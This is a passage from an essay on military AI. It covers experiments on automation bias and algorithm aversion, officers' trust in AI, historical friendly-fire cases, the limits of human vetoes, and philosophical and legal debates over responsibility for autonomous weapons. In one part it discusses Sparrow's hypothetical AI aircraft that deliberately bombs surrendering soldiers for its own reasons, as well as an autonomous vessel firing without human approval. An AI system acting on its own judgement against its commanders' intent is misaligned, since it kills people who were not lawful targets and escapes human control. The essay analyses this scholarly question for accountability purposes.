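Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate the aversion. The 516 cadet trials they counted are about the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received an algorithm's advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already correct and needed no change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

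Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, but the label "AI" or "human" made little difference to them. The civilians hardly responded to either description. The cadets' response to testing is the most encouraging result, because calibrated trust requires people to respond to evidence of reliability. Training may explain the difference between cadets and civilians, but the Army also selects its cadets, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

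Both experiments made the task easier than the captain's in one respect, because participants had to commit to an answer before they received any advice. A captain may first see the boat with a red box already around it, and so never form an independent opinion. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission.

Researchers tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to an abstract that Bruce Schneier reproduces in a blog post (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). Participants were averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, whereas many people would have expected automation bias. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

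People can be reluctant to follow a machine without being good at spotting its mistakes. Someone who rejected a third of recommendations at random would seem averse to the machine but would catch only a third of the bad ones. Explanations likewise help only if they make people more willing to accept good recommendations than bad ones.

People may also behave differently in war. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve some targets suggested by a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions taken in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders required. If so, the important decision was the commanders' choice of that level. An experiment that tests individual operators for bias would miss this, because an operator can carefully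 follow a bad procedure without showing any bias.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges in October 2023. Many were experienced officers from the group that will supply future US generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the experiment. Each officer read one of five scenarios. One was a baseline, and the other four described AI that helped with either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

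The officers' trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8% below the baseline. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, their support was about 6.5% above the baseline, and they supported the systems more than they trusted them by a statistically significant margin.

Lushenko considers this a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their preferences. A less worrying explanation is that an officer may believe the navy needs an autonomous patrol vessel because its enemies have them, and still intend to watch it closely. Such an officer would probably supervise it better than one who trusted it completely. But supporting the vessel without fully trusting it becomes dangerous if the officer approves it for patrols on which nobody can watch it.

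In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports another experiment from the same month, in which officers at the two colleges each rated nine imaginary systems. The systems varied in nine respects, such as precision, purpose and the number of civilians they killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 in the most precise systems and 0.59 in the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko put the sample at nearly 100 officers and cautioned that they do not represent the US military as a whole.

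One officer said that a strike system with no human to hold accountable should have "precision above 95% accuracy". A single accuracy figure is not enough. If a vessel classified 95% of attackers and 95% of civilian boats correctly, only about 9% of its alarms would be right on the fishing coast, where civilian boats far outnumber attackers. The officer's standard would protect fishermen only if it referred to the share of alarms that are right in the waters where the vessel will patrol.

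In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. These results are less reassuring about young officers than those of the West Point experiment. But Lushenko asked people how they felt about imaginary systems, and their answers may be a poor guide to what they would do with 15 seconds left. The West Point researchers observed what people did with bad advice.

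### Patriot, Vincennes and Minab

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, points out that Patriot, a US Army missile-defence system, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne equivalent, can both engage targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot. Operators of these systems have killed the wrong people, sometimes because they accepted what the system indicated and sometimes because they misread it.

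During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado that a battery's system had classified as a missile, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and say that established practice was to default towards the automated settings.

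The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. According to the British inquiry, their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms, and their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They therefore had little independent evidence to contradict the machine. They should also have been cautious because coalition aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles in the sky. Automation bias may explain part of what they did, but an unbiased crew with the same training and equipment could have made the same mistake.

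On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and carried the Aegis combat system. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis had measured the aircraft's height correctly, and people decided what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues therefore simplify what happened when they write that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

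The crew expected an attack and misread evidence against one. Those who reported that the airliner was descending may have sincerely believed their displays showed this, so it is misleading to say they simply distrusted the machine. They had little time to notice the mistake because the airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes.

Officers need to know which of a system's outputs to trust. Telling them to trust machines more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would have been bad advice for the Patriot crews. Aegis measured the airliner's height, whereas Patriot had to classify the Tornado from measurements, which can more easily go wrong. Similarly, the patrol vessel's captain should be quicker to doubt the vessel's conclusion that a boat is hostile than its figure for the boat's speed. Measurements can still be wrong, particularly if an enemy is interfering with the sensors.

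Critics of military AI also cite the deadly strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues relay a report that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in that war. Maven combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. The report is about the campaign as a whole, and it does not establish that AI selected the school as a target or that anyone accepted a wrong recommendation from a machine. Without evidence on those points, Minab cannot be counted as a case of automation bias.

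### How often people get it wrong unaided

To judge commanders who work with machines fairly, we have to consider the mistakes people make without them. The defence research organisation CNA (2018) reports that friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. CNA also describes a helicopter crew who took aim at a convoy carrying women and children because they thought they were preventing an attack. It concludes that requiring a human to make the final decision to fire will not eliminate the risks to civilians.

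The 17% figure is a share of casualties, not of decisions, so it cannot show whether a human or the patrol vessel would make fewer mistakes. It would rise if the enemy fought badly, even if American soldiers were no more careless.

Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader whose men fired on the wrong location in 2009, was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, and his unit had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. His radio intercepts and the reports from his snipers and machine-gunners all agreed, but they may not have been independent. If the snipers and machine-gunners knew from the intercepts that the enemy was closing in, they were expecting to see the enemy, which could have affected how they interpreted any movement. Their reports would then have added much less to the intercepts than Ramos had reason to think. Similarly, a captain who looks at the camera feed after the vessel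 has labelled a boat hostile may already expect to see a hostile boat.

These reports agreed, so the AI that Ramos thinks might have helped him would have found no contradictions if it had only compared them. A separate source, such as a sensor tracking his own men's positions, would have helped him more. Machines can improve a commander's judgement in this way only if they make different mistakes from the people they advise.

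### Whether a hurried veto is a real check

On the fishing coast, 40,000 contacts would produce about 199 false alarms and 196 correct alarms. Suppose a captain with several minutes and a separate camera vetoes 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones. The vessel then fires on about 20 civilian boats and 176 attackers, so about 90% of its engagements are right. Suppose instead that a captain with 15 seconds and only the vessel's own display vetoes 20% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct ones. The vessel then fires on about 159 civilian boats and 186 attackers, so 54% of its engagements are right. Without any veto, 50% would be right.

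These veto rates are invented, but the navy can measure real ones. It could insert unannounced false alarms into exercises and count how many the captain vetoes, then repeat the exercise late in a long watch or with several alarms at once. Without such tests, the navy does not know how much protection its captains' vetoes provide.

The default also matters, because if the captain does nothing, the vessel fires under a veto rule but holds fire under an approval rule. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to consider harmful inaction less blameworthy than harmful action. A captain who shares this attitude may find it easier to let the vessel fire than to veto its response to what could be a real attack. Under an approval rule, the same attitude would help protect the fishermen, as would a captain's failure to notice the alarm in time.

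Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, argues in *Trust in the Machine* that policymakers who insist on human judgement assume there is time for it. She imagines a destroyer whose captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission before it fires. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship. Her point about time is sound, because no one can review a decision in five seconds, and requiring permission could get the crew killed. This does not justify letting the patrol vessel fire without permission, because a fishing boat takes minutes to arrive and the vessel has no crew.

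Human approval can fail even when there is more time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Balis and O’Neill likewise warn that more human oversight will not by itself prevent accidental misuse. An officer can check the system only as well as the available information allows, so a second officer looking at the same screen may add very little.

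CNA found that moving decisions earlier was more successful. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures to reduce the risk to civilians, doing some critical tasks during planning so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure. An advance directive for the patrol vessel would likewise leave the captain fewer alarms to judge and more time for each.

A captain who must decide in a hurry whether to veto an attack can still catch gross mistakes, such as the vessel labeling a passenger ferry hostile, because they are obvious at a glance. The captain is much less likely to catch plausible mistakes, such as confusing a fast fishing boat with an attacker, which are the ones the vessel is most likely to make. A navy should therefore not use the captain's veto to justify a higher false alarm rate unless it has measured how often captains under the same pressure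 veto the attacks they should.

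## Whether anyone is morally responsible when the system acts on its own assessment

When a captain approves an attack in a hurry and gets it wrong, there is a human decision to examine, but in the original patrol vessel case nobody ordered the attack, approved it or even knew about it. The captain still has to answer for the sinking, but it is less clear that the captain or anyone else deserves blame. Some philosophers think that nobody does, and one influential argument is that armed forces should therefore not use such weapons.

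### The argument for a responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about learning machines in general. Matthias starts from the ordinary view that it is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With most machines, the operator has control because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine works as described, the operator is responsible for the results. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible.

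Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars. In one version, a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm by remote control, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. In the other, the vehicle has learned from its own journeys which ground is easy to cross, and it drives into the hole by itself. The operator gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the mistaken judgement depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. Matthias expects more and more machines to be like this. Society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control to be responsible for some of what they do.

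The captain's position after the link failed is a little like the technician's. But the space agency lost only its own vehicle, on a mission it had chosen. The fishermen died in an operation they had no part in choosing, and their deaths can't be shared across society the way the cost of compensating their families can.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It has reasons, perhaps that prisoners are costly to guard, but they do not justify the killing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

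1. An armed force may use a weapon only if someone can normally be responsible, in fairness, for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible for choices that the weapon made and the commander did not control.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Nobody else is responsible either, so an armed force may not use the weapon.

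Sparrow defends the opening premise as a matter of respect. Even an enemy's life matters enough that someone should accept responsibility for ending it, and the relatives are entitled to know who ended it and why. Without this, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Nobody could prosecute war crimes, either, without identifying the people responsible for them. He accepts that accidents in any war sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

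Designers who were not negligent have two defences. They may have warned the navy that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the navy took the risk by using it. And if the weapon learns, its choices increasingly reflect its experience, so blaming the designers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

Sparrow considers the commander's responsibility in more detail. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow thinks an officer might be responsible in the same way for an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, as a shell does not, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.

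The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering that could move us to pity, so damaging a robot or docking its wages would not be enough. If engineers built a robot whose suffering mattered in this way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare a person from the fighting. Thomas Simpson later described a similar dilemma about civilians' trust in robots. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

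Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be fully responsible for what they do. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a reply, since most people blame a commander who sends children to fight, whether or not the commander controlled each shot.

### The argument applied to the patrol vessel

The patrol vessel is a less dramatic case than Sparrow's aircraft because it misclassified a boat and had no plan to kill civilians. Sparrow concedes that the autonomous weapons of his time were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The vessel may resemble those weapons, but gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, while the captain has no such figure for kinds of boat that the trials left out. The argument about the vessel therefore depends less on whether the machine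 "chose" than on what people could foresee.

The table lists each candidate's best defence and what would defeat it. It also includes the officials who approved the vessel, whom Sparrow does not consider separately.

| Candidate | Defence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | They could not foresee this error, and they had warned the navy about unfamiliar boats | They hid a fault or skipped a check that competent engineers make |
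| Approving officials | They relied on trials that looked sound | They let the vessel fire without a link although no trial had covered this |
| Captain | Nobody could stop the attack once the link had failed | The captain sent the vessel among fishing boats without finding out what it would do if it lost contact |
| Vessel | It did not understand what it was doing | Nothing, for any vessel that now exists |

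An inquiry into a real sinking would often find that at least one person's defence fails, in which case that person is to blame in the ordinary way and there is no responsibility gap. The gap arises only if everyone's defence succeeds, which is most likely in a careful navy. It would be strange if these weapons were permissible only because of carelessness, so the argument for permitting them needs a better answer than that somebody probably made a mistake.

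### Control over whether to send the vessel

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the argument's premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. The captain could have saved the fishermen by keeping the vessel in port. Similarly, someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground cannot choose which child it bites, but does control whether it gets the chance to bite one. Himmelreich wants to support the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

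But this kind of control is very common. The harbour master who let the fishing boat leave that morning could also have prevented the deaths, and nobody would blame them. The captain and the harbour master differ in what they had reason to expect. Himmelreich deliberately focuses on control and sets aside knowledge, so his reply removes only half of the captain's defence.

The captain could have foreseen that the vessel might sink a fishing boat, even if not this particular sinking, because the 600 trials without an error did not rule out an error rate as high as 1 in 200. Being able to foresee the kind of harm is normally enough for blame. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame even though nobody could have known which child would run into the road.

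Sparrow could reply that this makes the captain responsible for taking a risk, not for the deaths. Another captain might take the same risk on the same coast and lose nobody, and it is hard to see why one should deserve more blame than the other. This difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of moral luck, applies equally to two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. People hold the unlucky driver responsible for the death, and if they are right to do so, autonomous weapons create no special obstacle to holding the captain responsible for the deaths.

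### Sharing responsibility among many people

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions is shared, rather than belonging to one person, because developers shape what the weapon can do, while officials and commanders decide where and how it may do it. He thinks commanders can restrict an autonomous weapon about as much as they can restrict soldiers, so they are responsible for it to roughly the same extent. How much blame each party deserves depends on what it did or failed to do that contributed to the wrong.

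How armed forces use AI supports this approach. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that many states are combining people and machines in teams, so it is misleading to think of military AI as a single weapon acting alone. The paper also warns against frameworks that make an accountability gap inevitable or put responsibility in the wrong place.

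But responsibility for a harm can be divided among several people only if at least one of them was at fault. Suppose the engineers had no pictures of one local type of boat, the testers lost two weeks to storms, an official extended the patrol area by ten miles, and the captain sailed at dusk. Together, these led the system to sink one of those boats. If one of these people was careless, that person is to blame for the carelessness. If they all acted reasonably, no one is to blame.

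One could blame the navy instead. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the evidence about its options and controls which one it takes. A navy plausibly meets these conditions. It may also be at fault when none of its members is, for example because it never made anyone responsible for comparing the patrol area with the list of boats in the trials. I think this answer partly succeeds, because a navy can admit a fault, pay compensation and change its procedures. But critics object that blaming an institution lets individuals escape blame, and that engineers, officials and sailors who know little of each other's work hardly form intentions together.

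### Measuring the human share

If blame depends on contribution, it would help to be able to measure contributions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure for people who work with a machine. For a weapon that classifies targets while a human has the final word, it is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is whether the system fires, and Y is the machine's classification of the target. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of an outcome whose possible values have probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when the result is certain and largest when all the values are equally likely. H(Z) is therefore an observer's uncertainty about whether the system will fire, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's classification.

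The human's share is 0 if the classification completely determines whether the system fires, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the classification gives no information about whether it fires. Between these values, it is the proportion of the uncertainty that comes from the human.

Douer and Meyer calculated the human's share for an imaginary weapon operating where one object in five was a real target. When the machine's ability to tell targets from other objects was more than double the human's, the human's share fell below 20%, even though the human could overrule the machine every time. This is because a sensible operator with much worse information mostly follows the machine. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, because that person may have a duty to control the outcome but little influence on it.

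The formula also applies to the two captains who vetoed alarms on the fishing coast, if the vessel never fires on a boat it judges harmless. The captain with several minutes and a separate camera has a share of about 22%, compared with about 8% for the captain with 15 seconds and only the vessel's display.

These figures should not be read as shares of blame. A captain who tossed a coin over every alarm would score about 22%, the same as the careful captain, because a coin toss is as hard to predict as good judgement. A captain who approved every alarm without looking would score 0 but would deserve more blame than either. The captain also scores 0 when the link is down, because the vessel's classification alone then decides whether it fires. The formula leaves out the decision to send the vessel, which Himmelreich thinks matters most.

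Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility, the influence a person has on outcomes, from the duties that come with a role, and they do not claim to measure blame. They warn that a person with little influence may bear unjustified liability and blame themselves for things they hardly affected. Their figures are averages over many possible encounters, so they do not give each person's share of responsibility for a particular sinking. The calculation for weapons also assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows exactly how well the machine performs and has all the time needed. A navy could still use the calculation before a patrol to check whether the person with the duty to control the vessel would have the means to do so.

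### Whether the machine decides anything

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) argues that the responsibility gap rests on a confusion, and he develops the point in an article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He argues that if a weapon is a moral agent, it makes real decisions and is responsible for them, and if it is not, it carries out decisions that people have made, and they are responsible. Sparrow's weapon, which decides for itself but bears no responsibility, fits neither case. Nobody may be responsible for a truly accidental death, but Robillard doesn't find this troubling, since the same is true of accidents without robots.

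On this view, the vessel never "judged" the fishing boat hostile in any morally relevant sense, because its action followed from people's choices. They selected its training data, decided how certain it had to be before firing and allowed it to fire without a link.

The argument's weak point is its claim that nothing lies between an agent and a tool. A six-year-old makes decisions but is not fully responsible for them, and a dog that bites a visitor is not carrying out its owner's decision. Sparrow used the example of child soldiers to argue that this middle ground exists. The vessel's software lacks a child's mind, but nobody decided that a boat of this shape, at this speed and in this light, should count as hostile. That classification emerged from the examples and training procedure that engineers chose.

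Robillard could reply that using a procedure with unpredictable results is itself a decision, and that people are responsible for it. I find this convincing for the patrol vessel, though it would be less convincing for a machine with aims of its own. But the question of risk remains, because even if humans made all the decisions, we still have to ask whether any of those decisions was wrong.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He treats autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools and holds the people who delegate tasks to them responsible, because they ought to recognise the tools' limits. As weapons become more capable, using them properly will take more foresight and competence, and he worries that many people, rather than no one, could come to share the blame for killings that machines carry out for them.

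### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that when blame does not fall naturally on anyone, someone could volunteer for it. Under this "blank check" responsibility, a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to be responsible for whatever the machines do, even without any other causal connection with the harm. That person receives the prestige of high office in return for accepting responsibility for events they cannot predict or control.

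Before the patrol, the fleet commander might sign a statement accepting responsibility for every shot the vessel fires. The families would then know whom to ask about the sinking.

People cannot make themselves guilty by signing something. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence and the court accepted, it would be punishing an innocent woman. By signing, the fleet commander can take on only accountability, meaning a duty to explain, apologise and resign. The signature may still affect blame indirectly, because someone who has to sign has a strong reason to read the trial reports first and is at fault if they do not.

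The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think such proposals assign responsibility only in name and risk creating scapegoats. In their 2022 account, responsibility must be fair, and the person held responsible must accept any blame as a judgement of their character and not just of their office. Nobody can foresee everything an adaptive weapon will do, so the people who design, develop or deploy one can only learn as much as possible about the risk, decide to go ahead, hope that nothing unexpected happens and accept the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit. It has to be voluntary, so a navy could not order the captain to make it or treat it as part of the job.

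They recommend that armed forces support people who make the gambit, for example by buying systems whose workings people can interpret, giving decision-makers a high level of technical knowledge, and setting up procedures for finding mistakes and making amends.

Even with this support, Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because an officer using a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so nobody may take this gamble with them. Taddeo and Blanchard extend the ban to enemy combatants, who may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that anyone who kills them will do so intentionally and not through a machine's unintended behaviour.

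The proposed line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is awkward in practice. It depends on the purpose of a weapon's use, so a weapon meant to destroy or disable equipment can count as non-lethal even if it might kill someone by accident. A vessel that fires nets to foul propellers would qualify, and Phalanx apparently would too when it shoots at missiles. But a navy might also claim that its armed patrol vessel attacks boats and not people, which would be absurd when there are people on the boats.

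Taddeo and Blanchard's argument may also condemn ordinary military decisions. An artillery officer knows that a shell may land in the wrong place and kill someone unintentionally, and a captain who sends out a nervous lieutenant risks the lives of anyone the lieutenant meets. If such risks are permissible when they are small and the reasons are good, it is hard to see why an error should be treated differently merely because a machine made it. Their ban is most persuasive when nobody can estimate the size of the risk, as with an adaptive weapon in an unfamiliar place.

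Accepting responsibility will not make officers more careful if they expect no consequences when the vessel does harm. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. But an officer who will suffer for every fishing boat the vessel sinks, and get no credit for the boats it spares that a tired crew would have sunk, has a reason to refuse the vessel even if it is safer. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that refusing AI which could reasonably reduce civilian harm may itself leave a commander with dirty hands.

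### Whether well-founded trust is an excuse

The captain in the original case would probably say, "I trusted it." To see how far this could excuse anyone, suppose a captain had much better reasons for that trust. The navy has run 30,000 trials, including trials with local boats, bad weather and lost links, without a wrongful engagement. Officials have approved the vessel for this coast. It is allowed to fire without a link because it is protecting a crowded troopship from raids and no crewed escort is available. The captain has studied all this and relies on the vessel exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The link fails, and the vessel sinks a fishing boat.

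This captain has a good defence, but it is not quite an excuse, because an excuse has to show that a person could not reasonably have known or avoided what happened. The captain knew in a general way that the system might attack wrongly, since even 30,000 clean trials leave room for a wrongful attack every eight months or so on a busy coast. Well-founded trust excuses the captain only for what the evidence gave no reason to expect. The captain must justify taking the known risk by showing that protecting the troopship was important enough and that there was no safer way to do it.

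If the justification is sound, the captain is not to blame. But it would be disturbing if the captain felt no more than a stranger reading about the sinking. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that bystanders do not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he didn't feel it. The captain's regret should go further than the driver's, because the captain knowingly accepted a risk to other people. Filler, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, holds that even people who use violence to prevent a greater evil are left with a "moral remainder", and that this burden must stay with the humans who decide how to use force. A captain can respond to this burden by meeting the families and pressing the navy to find out what went wrong.

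The captain has a duty to answer for trusting the system whether or not that trust was well founded, because nobody can know if it was until the captain has explained the reasons for it and someone has checked them.

The original captain will find this harder. That captain grew confident over quiet patrols on which the link was working, and the 600 trials supporting that confidence may never have included a lost link. The trust was sincere, but it also needed adequate evidence. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends her to sea full of emigrants. When she sinks, Clifford thought, the owner is guilty of their deaths, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The captain is less culpable than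 the shipowner if no doubts ever arose, or if a superior gave assurances about the vessel. But a captain who never asked how the vessel would behave without a link had no right to be confident about it.

If the captain with good evidence had instead sent a well-trained lieutenant who made the same mistake, the captain's position would hardly change. The captain had good grounds for the trust and so would not be to blame, but would still have reason for regret and a duty to answer for what happened. Earlier warnings would change that judgment. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that his superiors were also to blame, because they failed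 to limit the duties of someone who plainly could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. A captain who has watched the vessel mistake trawlers for attackers, and sends it among trawlers anyway, is open to the same criticism.

The difference is that we can ask whether the lieutenant was to blame. The lieutenant may have been careless and fired without using the binoculars, or may have done everything right, and the boat really did look like an attacker. In the second case, nobody is to blame for the fishermen's deaths, even though a human decided to fire. Crewed ships can therefore also cause wrongful deaths for which no one is culpable, and Sparrow accepts these as accidents.

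This makes Sparrow's opening premise difficult to defend. Suppose that, over ten years, crewed ships would sink ten fishing boats, four of them through a lieutenant's carelessness, while uncrewed vessels doing the same work would sink five, none through anyone's fault. The uncrewed vessels would then cause fewer sinkings for which nobody is to blame, five rather than six. The fishermen would surely prefer them because they sink fewer boats, but Sparrow's premise would forbid them because nobody is typically to blame for their mistakes.

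The figures are invented, and the argument fails if the uncrewed vessels sink as many boats as the crews do. A navy would struggle to prove that they sink fewer, since even 600 trials without an error could not show that the vessel was better than good officers. Better figures would also not give the families everything Sparrow thinks they are owed. The captain of the uncrewed vessel can tell them only why the vessel was there, not what the boat had looked like from the bridge or why it had seemed so dangerous, as a lieutenant could.

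## Who answers in law and within the armed forces

The fishermen's families may want more than an explanation, such as a trial or compensation for the boat and the lives lost. A criminal court can convict only a person who committed a crime, but a state can owe compensation even if nobody committed one. A navy can also remove a captain on grounds that would not prove guilt in court.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

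The doctrine of command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Its best-known early case involved General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) gives an estimate of 35,000 civilians killed by his troops. The American military commission that sentenced Yamashita to death called it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one soldier commits a murder, but held that a commander could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them.

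The US Supreme Court let Yamashita's conviction stand in 1946. It held that he had a duty to take whatever measures were within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. Lawyers often trace the test of what a commander "should have known" to this decision, although the Court's opinion describes the duty much more clearly than the knowledge required. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control of his troops. The patrol vessel's captain could make a similar complaint if an enemy had jammed the link.

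Later courts disagreed about how much a commander has to know. In the trial of the German High Command at Nuremberg, the judges required a personal dereliction, such as a failure to supervise that amounted to criminal negligence. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the commander "had reason to know", meaning that he had information that should have alerted him. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), is stricter. Under Article 28, the court can convict a military commander if:

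1. the commander had effective control over certain forces;
2. those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
3. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it;
4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation; and
5. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

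Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, explain that "should have known" sets a standard of negligence, because it obliges commanders to find out what their forces are doing even if nobody has warned them. The requirement of causation is less clear. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2016 and acquitted on appeal in 2018, some judges required a high probability that the crimes would not have happened if he had done his duty. Others thought that the prosecution did not have to prove any causal link.

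### Whether a machine can be the subordinate

Before a court could apply Article 28 to the sinking, it would have to decide whether the vessel counts as part of the captain's "forces". Buchan and Tsagourias think a weapon can count as part of a commander's forces. They are writing about autonomous weapons that attack computer networks, but most of their argument also applies to a ship. Soldiers and weapons both operate within an organised system through which a commander gives orders, monitors what happens and corrects it. Judges look for practical signs of control, such as the power to issue orders, replace subordinates and withdraw them from the field, and a commander has most of these powers over a weapon.

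The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, rejects this. He argues that command responsibility governs relationships between humans, and that a machine has no place in the relationships of authority and obedience that make up a chain of command. Buchan and Tsagourias themselves accept that a weapon cannot disobey. If it does something its commander did not expect, it has still carried out the order but processed the information differently.

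The dispute has practical consequences when the link to the vessel fails. International courts define effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. A captain who loses radio contact with a lieutenant can't prevent a crime, but can have the lieutenant arrested afterwards. The captain could never punish the vessel, so once the link fails there may be no effective control left. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss a similar case, the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges from inside a network that the worm's operators could not reach. They think a court would have to examine the commander's control over such a weapon case by case, and they add that the commander's duty to control it continues after launch.

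A subordinate's crime is even harder to find. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the vessel has no guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon might meet the legal definition of knowledge, since its sensors can register a circumstance and its code can determine the consequence. But they prefer to define a crime, for command responsibility, as the prohibited act, regardless of the state of mind behind it. They point out that a commander who lets a mentally impaired soldier kill civilians should not escape responsibility because the soldier is not culpable.

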